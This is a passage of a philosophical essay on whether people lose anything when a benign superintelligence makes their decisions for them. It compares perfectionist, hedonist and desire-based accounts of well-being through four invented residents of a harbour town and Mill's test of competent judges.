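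The debunking argument still shows that perfectionists can't rely on a widespread feeling that idle faculties are a pity, because people would probably have that feeling whether or not anything was lost. Even if the feeling faded in a world like the harbour town, that wouldn't settle the matter. Hedonists would say that an outdated habit had died out, and perfectionists would say that people could no longer see what they had lost. Perfectionists need an argument for why using these faculties is good, and welfarists still need an argument for why only pleasure or satisfied desire is good.

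### Wanting to do it oneself

Desire theorists can object to the result machine in a way that hedonists can't. People often care who does a thing as well as whether it happens. A father who wants to cook his daughter's birthday dinner doesn't get what he wants when an excellent dinner arrives from elsewhere. If Joan wants to plan her own life, a better plan from the machine would frustrate her desire. Tricking her into thinking she made the plan wouldn't help, because she wants to make it, not merely to believe that she did. Fletcher explains in *Desire fulfilment theory* that desire theorists likewise escape the usual objection about the experience machine, because they think well-being depends on the world really being as the person wants it.

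This reply works only for people who have the relevant desire. In Weijers's first study, 16% preferred Nozick's machine to reality. If they want the machine and care only about their experiences, a desire theorist has to say that they would be better off in the tank. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017), Lowe and Stenberg argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonists, it is one for desire theorists too. In *The Experience Machine* (2016), Bramble also doubts that desire theorists escape the problem. People who think life in the tank is poor usually think so for everyone, including those who were eager to get in.

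Nell doesn't want to run her own life, so a desire theorist who counts her actual desires finds nothing missing from it. The way she acquired those desires might make them poor evidence of what is good for her, but that is a separate question. A desire theorist also can't easily say that she ought to acquire Joan's desire. If she acquired and satisfied it, she would have one more satisfied desire, but she would gain just as much from an equally strong new desire for figs, which the machine could quickly satisfy.

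Nozick rejects this way of thinking about value. In 1989, he wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. The connection he means includes altering reality and creating something new. If he is right, Nell is missing something that matters even though she has never wanted it. But he does not explain why acting on the world should be good for someone who is content to let a machine do it.

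## Why do perfectionists count unused faculties as a loss in themselves?

Perfectionists try to supply the reason that Nozick left out. They start from what sort of being Nell is, not from what she wants, and they argue in four steps:

1. Human beings have certain characteristic powers, including practical reason.
2. Developing and exercising these powers is good for a human being.
3. Someone who leaves every decision to a machine develops and exercises them less.
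4. That person's life is therefore worse in this respect, even if it is better in others.

The story stipulates that the third step is true of Nell, so the argument depends on the first two. Its conclusion is fairly modest, since a perfectionist can accept it and still admit that Nell has a good life, and even that her pleasures make up for the loss.

### Aristotle on function and activity

Aristotle gave the classic version of the argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that a flute player or sculptor does well by performing the characteristic activity of their craft well. He then looks for the characteristic activity, or function, of human beings. He concludes that it is activity guided by reason, because humans share growth with plants and perception with horses and oxen. The human good is therefore rational activity done well, which for Aristotle means with virtue, over a complete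 life.

The argument has two well-known gaps. A human being may have no function, even if sculptors and eyes do. And even if reasoning well makes someone a good specimen of humanity, it may not be good *for* that person, just as a knife doesn't benefit from being sharp. Aristotle's defenders reply that living things differ from knives because they can flourish. A sapling that grows up in the dark is doing badly, regardless of what anyone wants it for. Unlike a sapling, though, Nell has a point of view on her own life.

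Aristotle also holds that having a virtue is not enough for happiness. A man could have every virtue and be asleep, or do nothing all his life, and nobody would call him happy except to defend a theory at all costs. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete and not to the finest and strongest people present.

Farida, who has excellent judgment but doesn't use it, is like a spectator at a contest she could have entered. Aristotle thinks a power like hers exists to be used, as sight exists for seeing, and someone with perfect eyes who spent a lifetime in darkness would have little reason to be glad of them. His example of the sleeping man concerns a whole life spent asleep, since nobody thinks a man loses anything by a night's sleep. Farida could likewise take a long holiday from making decisions without much loss, but not a permanent one.

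### Measuring the loss

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka tries to measure how much of the human good a life contains. He takes human nature to include certain bodily powers and two kinds of rationality. Theoretical rationality is the power to form beliefs for good reasons, and practical rationality is the power to form aims and carry them out. At their best, the two kinds produce knowledge and achievement, respectively.

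Hurka (2024) counts something as an achievement only if a person pursues a goal competently and reaches it, and the competence helps explain the success. Pursuing a goal competently means choosing a method because of its chance of working, when few or no available methods have a better chance. The chance need not be high. A sprinter with a 30% chance of Olympic gold achieves something by winning, while someone who wins a lottery does not, because a ticket is almost certain to lose.

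In the second lecture, *Degrees of Value in Knowledge and Achievement*, Hurka (2024) explains what makes some knowledge and achievements more valuable than others. One factor is the number of things a person knows or achieves, though near-duplicates add little. Another is their extent. A law of motion covers every object at every time, while the number of blades of grass on a lawn concerns one lawn at one moment. A goal has greater extent if it covers more years, places or people. Further increases in extent have to add less and less value, or knowing one law of physics would be worth more than a lifetime of ordinary knowledge.

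Hurka thinks the organisation of beliefs and goals may matter even more. A belief gains value when a person uses it to explain other things they know, and a goal gains value when they achieve other goals as a means to it. Variety also matters, so a worker achieves little by repeating one movement all day on an assembly line.

Hurka offers a deliberately simple scoring rule in which each goal a person achieves earns one point, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose Joan decides in September to stage a play about the harbour the following summer. She needs a script, so she interviews old sailors and writes scenes. She also needs a cast, so she finds actors and rehearses them. These four tasks earn one point each. The script and the cast earn three each, because two tasks served each of them, and the play earns seven, because six other goals served it. Joan's total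 is 17. Seven unconnected goals would have earned only seven points, and one goal reached by six separate steps would have earned 13.

Farida wants to see the same play. She asks the machine for it, and it writes the play, trains the actors and puts it on. The audience laughs in the same places. By the same rule, Farida earns three points, one for asking and two for the play. If the machine had predicted her wish before she asked, she would have achieved nothing.

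Suppose a storm ruins Joan's opening night. Hurka suggests that a goal pursued competently but without success might keep half its value, so her play would earn three and a half points, and everything below it would keep its full score. Joan would then have 13.5 points even though her play failed, more than the three Farida gets for succeeding. The points measure only what each woman achieved. The comparison would look absurd if they measured how well the evening went, but a perfectionist can count the audience's disappointment separately.

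Hurka also gives credit for pursuing one aim through the whole year. Someone who carried out a different three-level project each season, with one goal at each level, would earn six points a season, or 24 for the year. Hurka multiplies the 17 points of a structure like Joan's by four to get 68. This counts all seven goals in every season, although only three are under way at once. Counting just those three gives 11 points a season and 44 for the year, still far more than 24. The exact figures don't matter to Hurka, who uses them only to illustrate the claim that a life organised around long-term aims exercises practical reason more fully than a life spent moving from one small thing to the next.

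### When asking the machine always works best

Hurka's definition of competence is hard to apply in the harbour town. If the machine is better at everything, asking it for a play is always the most reliable way to get a good one, so Joan seems to be pursuing her goal incompetently. The answer must be that her goal is to stage the play herself, which she can't do by asking the machine. Games are similar, because their rules forbid the easiest way of reaching the goal. But Joan's project then counts as an achievement only because she cares about who does it. Hurka says that achievement is good whether or not anyone wants it, yet in a state of deep redundancy people might achieve hardly anything difficult unless they wanted to do it themselves.

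The requirement that competence explain success also means that Joan can earn full credit for some activities but not others. When she plans her week well and it goes well, her planning explains the result, even though the machine could have corrected her. Nothing she says about the harbour budget explains the outcome, so she can earn at most partial credit for arguing competently.

Hurka cares less that the budget is only an exercise, because the points depend on the form of a goal and not on its worth. This is how he explains why we admire people who master chess or build up a company whose product is no better than its rivals'. An elaborate plan to torture thousands of people would also score well, so Hurka has to add that the evil of the goal outweighs or cancels the achievement. The philosopher James Griffin required an achievement to have an independently worthwhile goal. On that view,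 Joan's work on what she owes her sister is more clearly valuable than her evenings on the council.

A machine can give people knowledge more easily than achievement. If it explains to Nell why the harbour floods at certain tides, and she follows the explanation and uses it to make sense of last winter's flood, the understanding is as much hers as if a teacher had helped her. Nobody can give her an achievement like this. So if the machine is a good teacher, the loss that worries perfectionists may be mainly a loss in practical reason. Nell would still exercise some practical reason, because she talks to her friends every day and Hurka counts conversation as a significant achievement.

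### Human nature or a list of goods

Hurka and Aristotle both appeal to human nature to explain why these activities are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names John Finnis, Griffin and Richard Arneson among the perfectionists who offer only a list of goods. Finnis's list includes practical reasonableness, and Griffin's includes accomplishment.

A list of goods can include pleasure and friendship without proof that they develop anything essentially human. But a hedonist will ask why practical reason is on the list, and "because it is good" won't persuade anyone who doubts it. An account of human nature could offer a better answer because, as Gilabert points out, it would explain what the goods on the list have in common and why they matter to the people who have them.

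The two approaches also tend to differ over how much is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that if the good is the fullest development of human nature, a very gifted person who stops at a modest level has fallen short. If the good is a list of things, it is more natural to think that a successful life needs only a certain amount of knowledge, friendship and so on. Farida's years on the bench might then have given her all the practical reason her life needed, but this could not be true of Nell, who has never had any.

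### Which powers count as human nature?

Many characteristically human activities hardly seem worth cultivating. Bernard Williams noted that humans light fires and have sex without regard to season. They may also be the only animals that deliberately torment one another psychologically. In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dale Dorsey (2024) adds farming and asks why developing the ability to farm should benefit someone who has no interest in crops or animals.

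Hurka responds by narrowing human nature to properties that are essential to human beings and that they have as living things. Philip Kitcher objected in *Essence and Perfection* (1999) that some human beings lack powers that Hurka calls essential, including rationality. Hurka had suggested treating such people as almost human and extending to them some of the concern we owe to others. Gilabert finds this label distasteful and unnecessary, which seems right, because a theory of what is good for people shouldn't have to classify some of them as less than fully human.

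Narrowing human nature also risks leaving out things that plainly do people good. Dorsey's example is P. G. Wodehouse's character Bertie Wooster, who escapes his aunt's angry telegrams by spending a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon is good for Bertie, but it's hard to name an important human power that he exercises. Gwen Bradford replies that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is itself part of human nature. Dorsey thinks this makes the account of human nature too broad, since seeking sex in all seasons is just as characteristic of humans, and someone who wanted sex only in winter would be no worse off for it.

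Residents of the harbour town have many afternoons like Bertie's, so perfectionists need a way to say that these are good for them. The simplest is to treat pleasure as a separate good alongside the use of one's powers, as Hurka is willing to do. Perfectionism then no longer explains everything that makes a life go well, but the argument about Nell doesn't depend on its doing so.

Dorsey's newer objection is that perfectionists may be wrong to base a person's good on being human. Suppose the Neanderthals had survived and lived among us as friends and colleagues, with the same intelligence and language. It would be absurd to think that a Neanderthal's good was fundamentally different from her neighbour's because she belonged to another species. David Brink and others avoid this result by defining human nature as the capacity for practical deliberation, whatever species a person belongs to.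 Dorsey considers this an improvement but says they still have to explain why deliberating, of all the things people do, should determine what is good for them.

A superintelligence raises a similar difficulty for Aristotle. He picked out reason partly because nothing else on earth had it, but in the harbour town the machine reasons better than anyone. Gilabert takes up Nozick's answer that if we found beings on a distant planet who could reason as we do, we wouldn't conclude that reasoning had stopped being good for us. Gilabert therefore drops human nature from the theory. In his version, people's good consists in developing and exercising their valuable capacities, "in some appropriate overall schedule", whether or not other beings share them.

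Gilabert treats judgments about good lives as evidence of which capacities are valuable, and holds that those capacities explain why the lives are good. This looks circular, but Gilabert answers that evidence and explanation are different relations. Doctors reason in the same way when they infer an infection from a fever that the infection caused.

That answers the charge of circularity, but it also removes one way to persuade hedonists. A hedonist who accepted an independent theory of human nature might have been argued into perfectionism. Gilabert's evidence is our sense that people's lives go well when they use their powers and badly when they squander them, and we might have that sense only because those powers have been useful. The revised theory is a coherent account of what perfectionists believe, though it gives people who disagree little new reason to believe it.

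### Must a good engage the person whose good it is?

Dorsey's question about farming also applies to practical reason. Why should planning her own life be good for Nell, who doesn't care about it at all?

Dorsey's own solution keeps the structure of perfectionism but makes valuing things the power that matters most to a person's good. On this view, people flourish by valuing well, which requires at least that their values fit together, and by having what they value come about. Dorsey imagines someone who values hearing a Beethoven symphony and doesn't mind whether they go to a concert or sit in a comfortable chair while a spouse puts on the record. Dorsey sees no loss in choosing the chair. If the listener had preferred the concert, staying at home would have been worse.

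On this form of perfectionism, people may lose nothing when a machine gives them what they want. It meets the objection about engagement, but it gives up the claim that separates most perfectionists from desire theorists in the case of the harbour town. Dorsey rightly points out that valuing something is more than wanting it, and that some things may be inappropriate to value, but neither difference gives Farida a reason to start deciding things.

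Other philosophers combine the two requirements, so that a person benefits from an objective good only by enjoying it. This is a stronger requirement than adding pleasure to a list of goods. With such a list, as Hurka (2019) notes in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, intense enough mindless pleasure could make up for having no objective goods, and impressive enough achievements could make up for having no pleasure. If a good life needs both together, Nell is missing something, but forcing her to make plans she hated would not provide it, because she would have to come to enjoy planning.

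Perfectionists can also say that practical reason is unlike farming, because people can't form an aim without coming to care, at least a little, about something. If Nell began to plan, she would have projects that mattered to her. This reply explains why Joan's good engages her, since she already uses the faculty, but it works less well for Nell because it appeals to what she would care about if she were different. Perfectionists have to accept that a person's life can lack something even though nothing in her present outlook would lead her to miss it. They might compare Nell to a child brought up without friends who has never thought of wanting any. Most people would think that child deprived, though they may be assuming that the child is lonely.

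### A bad thing, or only a missing one?

Even if exercising a faculty is good, leaving it idle isn't necessarily bad. Someone who has never heard music lacks a good but doesn't have something bad, as a person in pain does. Hurka's scoring rule gives zero to a goal that someone pursues incompetently and fails to reach. An unused faculty therefore also scores zero, and a contented life can still be good even if many faculties go unused.

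Perfectionists have found it hard to explain why anything is positively bad. Bradford's abstract for the talk "Perfectionist Bads?", reprinted in Atheist Ethicist's *RoME 2018 03* (2018), gives pain, failure and friendlessness as obvious examples that the theory struggles to explain, and proposes a new framework, tripartite perfectionism. Fletcher's *A Painful End for Perfectionism?* judges this framework better than earlier attempts but concludes that it still can't explain why all bad pains are bad. In *Failure*, Bradford argues that the badness of failing is not simply the inverse of the value of achievement.

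Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, considers children whom a cult or a totalitarian state keeps in ignorance. They may be happy and succeed at what they do, and their guru or dictator may even be benevolent, yet something terrible seems to have happened to them. To explain why, Kauppinen appeals to aims built into reason. Theoretical reason aims at getting the world right, so someone whose reasoning leads to a badly distorted picture of it has failed, not merely missed out.

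The residents of the harbour town are not deceived, and this sort of failure requires some use of reason. Nell hardly ever tries to work out what to do, so she hardly ever gets it wrong. Joan can make a foolish plan, and is the most exposed of the four to failure. If failures of reason are the only positive bads here, a passive life avoids the bads as well as missing the goods. Arthur's case may be worse, because Gilabert counts diminishing one's powers, as well as squandering them, among the ways a life goes badly. That could make his decay bad in a way that Nell's undeveloped potential is not. But it may only seem worse because we can see what he used to have.

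If idleness is only a missing good, enough of something else can compensate for it, and the superintelligence may simply have given Nell a less good life than it could have. But if stunting a faculty is bad in itself, raising a child as Nell was raised looks more like an injury. The perfectionist argument set out at the start supports only the weaker claim, that idleness is a missing good.

### A loss to Nell or to the world

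Some perfectionists believe that great art and science have value beyond anything they do for people's lives. If only the works themselves matter, the world need not lose anything when people are idle, because a superintelligence can produce the works. If it matters that human excellence exists, the world does lose something when people stop exercising their powers, but raising one more person like Joan could make up for that loss, even if Nell stayed as she is.

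Most people troubled by Nell's life would not be satisfied with that. They think she herself has missed something, which commits them to perfectionism about well-being. An appeal to human nature doesn't fully support this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if the goal is to develop human nature, it is something of a mystery why each person's own development should have special value for that person. Lists of goods handle this more easily, because their proponents can say from the start that the items are ingredients of a successful life for the person living it.

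### Verdicts on the four residents

The different versions agree that Nell has missed something more often than they agree about Farida.

| Version | Nell: never developed | Arthur: decayed | Farida: kept but unused | Joan: used, little depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Has never lived the active life | Lived it once | Lived it once, now like the sleeper | Lives it |
| Hurka | A few small achievements | Large achievements, all past | Large achievements, all past | Many achievements, mostly of small extent |
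| List with a threshold | Falls short | May have had enough | May have had enough | Is getting enough |
| Gilabert | Has not developed a valuable capacity | Has lost one | Has one that lies idle | Is exercising one |
| Dorsey | May barely count as someone who values things | Loses little if he still gets what he values | Loses nothing if she doesn't mind who decides | Benefits from deciding because she values it |

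On Hurka's measure, Farida's intact judgment currently counts for no more than Arthur's ruined judgment, because the measure includes only goals that a person actually pursues. Gilabert's version can still rank her above him, because she has kept her power of judgment. The reference to a schedule also leaves room for rest after a working life, so Arthur's and Farida's present idleness may matter less than Nell's lifelong idleness.

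Joan does well on almost every version of perfectionism, although little depends on what she does. Perfectionists should expect this if using a faculty is good in itself. But by Hurka's measure she still ranks below Arthur at forty in the extent of her goals. His decisions shaped the lives of everyone who used the harbour, while hers affect a sister, a few friends and a play. Because he was needed, his goals had an extent that Joan's can't easily match, even if being needed has no value of its own.

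## Would people who know both kinds of life choose the more demanding one?

Hedonists and perfectionists disagree about whether Joan's life is better than Nell's, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed settling such disputes by asking people who had tried both kinds of life.

Mill held that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends. He was answering critics who thought this doctrine fit only for pigs. His predecessor Jeremy Bentham had measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so poetry was better than push-pin, a simple children's game, only if it gave people more pleasure. Mill thought that mental pleasures usually ranked higher on this measure because they last longer and cost less. But he also held that some kinds of pleasure are better in themselves than others.

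Mill holds that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If they also prefer it knowing that it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other that they could enjoy, he concludes that its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters. If these people disagree, he accepts the majority's judgment.

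Mill was certain that people equally able to enjoy both kinds of life would choose the one that uses their higher faculties. He thought no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was better satisfied. A fool might disagree, in Mill's view, but he knows only his own kind of life.

If Mill is right, a hedonist can rank the four residents of the harbour town differently even if their pleasures are equal in amount, because those pleasures may differ in quality. Mill also separates happiness from contentment, because someone with few capacities is easy to satisfy but may be less happy. Hedonists could then prefer Joan's life without believing that using a faculty is good even if no one enjoys it. Perfectionists, who so far have had little to offer but intuitions, could cite the preferences of people who have known both kinds of life.

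### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp (1997), in *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, argues that for Mill the judges' preference is only evidence that a pleasure is better, and doesn't make it better. Mill says that we also rely on people who have experienced both to tell us which of two pains is sharper, and a pain isn't sharper because someone says so. The judges could therefore be wrong, although a majority is more likely to be right than a minority.

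Crisp uses a thought experiment to explain what "higher" means. An angel offers a soul waiting to be born a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster's pleasure never fades, and the angel will make its life as long as the soul likes.

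If only intensity and duration count, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's, which many people can't believe. Even if each year of Haydn's life were worth a thousand of the oyster's, the oyster would overtake him after 77,000 years. Crisp thinks Mill avoids this conclusion by denying that the two pleasures can be measured on the same scale. On this reading, no amount of the oyster's pleasure could outweigh some limited amount of Haydn's, perhaps just the pleasure of conducting a symphony at Oxford when he received his degree. Davies, in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures*, sets out an even stronger interpretation, on which people would refuse to trade away even the smallest amount of a higher pleasure.

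As Crisp admits, a sharp break in value is puzzling if pleasures shade into one another. We can imagine a long row of residents between Nell, who decides nothing, and Joan, who plans her whole life, with each resident making one more decision a week than the one before. If no amount of Nell's pleasures could match Joan's, somewhere in the row one extra decision a week must make a difference that no amount of pleasure could make up for.

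Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, avoids the puzzle by treating quality and quantity as separate features that people can trade against each other, as when they choose between one good bottle of wine and several ordinary ones. A higher pleasure is then worth more than the same amount of a lower one, but enough of the lower one can outweigh it. Saunders argues that this reading can also deal with the oyster, though not with a fixed rate of exchange.

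Trade-offs also fit better with how people live. Crisp would give up any amount of gentle massage to read Jane Austen, but he thinks it quite rational to give up just *Northanger Abbey* for a huge and varied supply of lower pleasures. Sensible judges in the harbour town might choose to make the important decisions themselves and let the machine pick their dinners. Mill himself describes a happy life as a mixture of pleasures, with "a decided predominance of the active over the passive".

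### More pleasure, or something besides pleasure?

Henry Sidgwick was a hedonist who thought that Mill had abandoned the theory. He argues in *The Methods of Ethics* that all pleasures have pleasantness in common, so a person who wants only pleasure must always prefer the more pleasant one. When people call the pleasures of mutual affection better than those of appetite, they often mean only that the pleasures of affection are more pleasant, which is a difference in quantity. If they mean that affection is nobler though less pleasant, their reason for preferring it isn't hedonistic.

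The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar objection using an analogy, which Fletcher (2008) discusses in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*. If colour were the only good thing, Moore argued, there would be no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were somehow more of a colour. Fletcher finds it unclear why a hedonist has to accept this. Pleasures might differ in their own nature, as Mill seems to have thought, and a hedonist could say that some kinds are better without saying that they are more of a pleasure.

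Fletcher also argues against Moore using Moore's own idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose Joan gets five units of pleasure from planning a garden, Nell gets five from lying in the sun, and planning is worth nothing by itself. Joan's pleasure and planning together might still be worth ten, and Nell's pleasure and sunbathing only five. Fletcher claims only that this would make Mill's view consistent, not that Mill had it in mind.

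Even if Mill's view is consistent, it may be poorly motivated. Crisp suggests that Mill could respond to the question of why using a higher faculty should double the value of a pleasure by saying that it just does. Bentham has to say the same about why pleasure is good at all. But if nobility can make an enjoyment more valuable, it is hard to see why nobility should be worth nothing without the enjoyment. On this view, Joan's planning would stop adding anything to her life once she stopped enjoying it, however well she did it. Crisp seems right to think that Mill's view leads away from hedonism.

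Some readers think Mill had already abandoned hedonism. David Brink points out in *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that "pleasure" can mean either a feeling or an activity, as when someone says that surfing is her greatest pleasure. Mill lists music and health among pleasures, and his judges prefer a "manner of existence" rather than a sensation. If the higher pleasures are activities, then using one's faculties is part of happiness and not merely a cause of it.

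Brink also draws on an argument by the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green. Mill says that people's unwillingness to sink to a lower kind of life is best called a sense of dignity. But people with that sense must already think that the higher life has dignity. They enjoy it because they see it as valuable, so its value can't come from their enjoyment. In *On Liberty*, Mill considers a man very like Nell. The man lets others choose his plan of life, and they might guide him along a good path and keep him out of harm's way. Mill asks what will be "his comparative worth as a human being", not whether he enjoys himself.

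According to a review of Brink's *Mill's Progressive Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brink does not consider the case for this perfectionist reading conclusive, because Mill seems to accept three different accounts of the good. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, instead bases a perfectionist reading on the failures of development that Mill describes in his *Autobiography*. In her part of Donner and Fumerton (2009), on Mill's moral and political philosophy, Wendy Donner also treats the development and use of the higher faculties as central to Mill's idea of happiness, but she still counts him as a kind of hedonist.

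If Brink is right that Mill was a perfectionist from the start, Mill can't lead hedonists to perfectionism by steps they accept. The judges' preference might still matter to a desire theorist who cares about informed desires. Hedonists will answer, as Sidgwick did, that the judges either find the demanding life more pleasant or want something besides pleasure.

### What people actually prefer

Mill calls it "an unquestionable fact" that people who know both kinds of life prefer the more demanding one, but he never did a survey. Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate*, argues that Mill treats the question as empirical but relies on inconclusive evidence. Most of Mill's examples involve exchanges that nobody can make, such as turning into a pig. A person could refuse to become a fool for life and still choose undemanding pleasures most evenings.

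Mill explains those evenings by saying that people often give in to the nearer pleasure although they know it is worth less, just as they ruin their health with indulgences while knowing that health matters more. That is surely true of some people. But if every choice of the easier pleasure counts as weakness, no choice could be evidence against his view.

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues studied a related question: what ordinary people think makes a life good for the person living it. They report in the abstract, quoted on the Edenbaum Studio blog (2022), that in two experiments people counted happiness, satisfied desires and good objective conditions as parts of well-being, and that happiness mattered most to them. Such people might well think that Nell lacks something, but they would probably think her worse off if she ran her own life and was miserable.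 The participants were judging someone else's life and did not need to have lived both ways themselves, so the results can't confirm or refute Mill's claim.

A direct test would need people who had spent years running their own lives and years letting someone else run them. Researchers would have to check that each person could still enjoy both, and ask about whole ways of life as well as single afternoons. Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, attributes to Mill the broader view that people test their ideas of the good by living according to them. The harbour town would be a very large experiment of this kind, but living there might leave people unable to report the result.

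### Who may vote once the capacity has gone?

Mill knew that many people who begin with high enthusiasms become idle and selfish with age. He denied that they had compared the two kinds of pleasure and chosen the lower. The capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", he wrote, which dies easily without nourishment, and most young people soon lose it if their work and company give them no chance to use it. They then take up lower pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy.

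This is a problem for his own test. Suppose a hundred people in the harbour town ran their own lives for twenty years and then let the machine run them for another twenty. Thirty of them, like Arthur, have lost the capacity to run their lives, and all thirty prefer the passive life. Of the seventy who still have it, 45 prefer the demanding life and 25 the passive one. The passive life wins by 55 to 45 if everybody votes, but the demanding life wins by 45 to 25 if only the seventy vote.

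The thirty people who can no longer enjoy the demanding life would matter even if nearly all the others chose it. If 66 of the other seventy did, that would be 94% of the people who could still enjoy it, which Mill could fairly call "almost all", but only 66% of the whole hundred.

There is a good case for leaving the thirty out. Nobody would ask a man who had lost his sense of smell to choose between two wines, even if he had drunk both for years. Arthur can consult his memory, but Sidgwick warns against relying on that. When an old man tells a young one that some pleasure isn't worth the sacrifice, the young man can't know whether the old man still remembers the full delight of it, or ever felt it. Arthur may say that running the harbour was never worth the worry, but he may remember only the worry. His preference may also be adaptive, formed by adjusting to what he can still do.

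Excluding the thirty is fair only if we can establish their loss without looking at how they voted. Mill offers little evidence that idle people have lost the higher capacity beyond their idleness. A better test would give the thirty some real choices and see whether they could reason them through. Arthur would fail, since he can't choose between two holidays. But suppose ten of the others planned as well as ever but no longer enjoyed it. Mill requires judges who can enjoy both lives, so he would exclude these ten as well. They might object that they lost interest in planning after thorough experience of it, which is the sort of thing a judge ought to be able to report.

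The same requirement applies to people who prefer the demanding life. Plato argued that the philosopher's life is more pleasant than the sensualist's because the philosopher has tried both. Sidgwick replies that the philosopher may be unusually bad at enjoying his senses, while the sensualist may feel only a little of the philosopher's delight. Crisp accepts that this is true of some people but not all, because many of the philosophers whose judgement about philosophy he trusts also enjoy physical pleasures. But 20 of the 45 in the harbour town might be people who could never spend an idle afternoon without feeling guilty. If they have never properly enjoyed the passive life, they aren't competent to compare it with the demanding one.

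| Who may vote | For the demanding life | For the passive life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 45 | 55 | Passive life wins |
| The 70 who can still enjoy the demanding life | 45 | 25 | Demanding life wins |
| The 50 who can enjoy both | 25 | 25 | Tie |

These numbers are invented, but every row follows from the same preferences. The result depends on the rule for choosing judges, and people who already favour one life will be tempted to favour the rule that supports it.

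If later generations grow up like Nell, the town will eventually have no competent judges. On Crisp's reading, the judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is higher, so the demanding life might still be better, but nobody could know that from experience. If their preference is instead what makes a pleasure higher, there is a stranger consequence: Joan's life would seem to stop being better once nobody was left who could prefer it. Anyone who holds that view would do better to appeal to what people would prefer if they knew both lives, whether or not such people exist.

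If the town held the vote early, before anyone's capacity had decayed, people would have let the machine decide for perhaps a month, which is too short to learn much about living that way for forty years. By the time they knew the passive life well, many of them might no longer be fit to judge the more demanding one.

Farida escapes this problem because technology has preserved her judgment through years of disuse. She is the kind of witness Mill needs, and she lets the machine decide. Mill doubted that anyone equally open to both kinds of pleasure had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower", so he would have to say she drifted into her way of life without really choosing it. He may be right, since she just never bothers to overrule the machine. But even she can't say what it is like to be Arthur. The best witness to Nell's life would be someone who had grown up as Nell did and learned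 to run her own life as an adult.

### Pride and changed people

Someone who has spent ten painful years learning to make her own decisions would probably be proud of it, and pride might distort her verdict, because she wouldn't want to hear that she could have kept her easier life. Mill excludes preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation, but not those that come from pride, which he mentions as one possible reason why people who know both kinds of life choose the more demanding one. Even in a secret ballot, where she couldn't impress anyone else, she would still want to think well of herself.

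Mill might not want to remove the sense of dignity. He says it is so essential to the happiness of people who feel it strongly that they can't want anything that conflicts with it for more than a moment. This makes the demanding life better for them, but it may not make it better for Nell. Mill thinks people have this sense roughly in proportion to their higher faculties, so hers is presumably weak.

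The philosopher L. A. Paul has described a deeper problem with witnesses who have changed. Some experiences are transformative, which means, as Villiger explains in a survey of the debate, that they teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and radically change their point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which can alter a person's plans and the company she prefers.

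Paul's best-known example, from *The Transformative Experience* (2014), is of someone with a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All her friends and relatives have done it and tell her it is wonderful. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul argues that she can't compare the two lives for herself, because she can't know what being a vampire is like until she is one. Her friends' enthusiasm may show only that people enjoy being vampires once they have changed.

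Nell faces much the same problem in deciding whether to learn to run her own life. Joan recommends it, but she already has the concerns that make it worthwhile. Arthur recommends leaving everything to the machine, but he has changed too. Sidgwick noticed this difficulty long before Paul. He observes that most refined intellectual pleasures need training, which doesn't always work, so a person who would have to give up other pleasures for it may reasonably doubt whether the sacrifice is worth making.

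Some of Paul's critics think that the testimony of others can tell people enough, or that ordinary methods for choosing under uncertainty can handle what testimony leaves out. Paul's *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) discusses whether testimony is enough. Testimony would be most useful when witnesses regretted their own change. If many people who had learned to plan wished they hadn't, while hardly anyone who had given up planning missed it, their regrets would count against Mill even though everyone had changed. The opposite pattern would support him. But people must still be able to imagine planning to regret giving it up, so regret may be rarest among those who have lost most of the ability.

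### Could a superintelligence settle it?

The machine in the harbour town has never lived either life as a human being, so it may not be a good judge between them, even though it knows more about human lives than any resident. Even if it has experiences and loves hard problems, that is little evidence of what would be good for Nell. Sidgwick thought we could trust another person's experience only if they are as susceptible to the pleasures in question as we are, and he doubted that we could be sure of this even between two human beings.

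The machine might be better at predicting what human judges would say. It could predict how Nell would vote after ten years of each life, or restore Arthur's judgment and ask him again. The town could then get a verdict without depending on whoever happened to have the right experience, even after the last competent judge had died.

The prediction, though, depends on whose votes count. The machine could forecast the results in all three rows of the table perfectly, but those forecasts wouldn't establish which row matters. Someone would still have to decide whether a person who no longer enjoys planning has lost a capacity or only a taste, and more data about how people would vote won't settle that.

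Sidgwick holds that only the person who has a feeling knows directly how pleasant it is, and only while it lasts. But he thinks that when people call one pleasure more elevated than another, they are really judging the circumstances in which the feeling arises, by a standard that others can apply too. If he is right, the machine would know only secondhand how pleasant Joan's life was, but it could judge as well as anyone how noble her life was. Hedonists would ignore its opinion about nobility, since they think only pleasantness counts. Perfectionists would want to hear its reasons, and if the reasons were good, they would no longer need the vote of people who know both kinds of life.

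## Is it enough to be able to use a faculty without using it?

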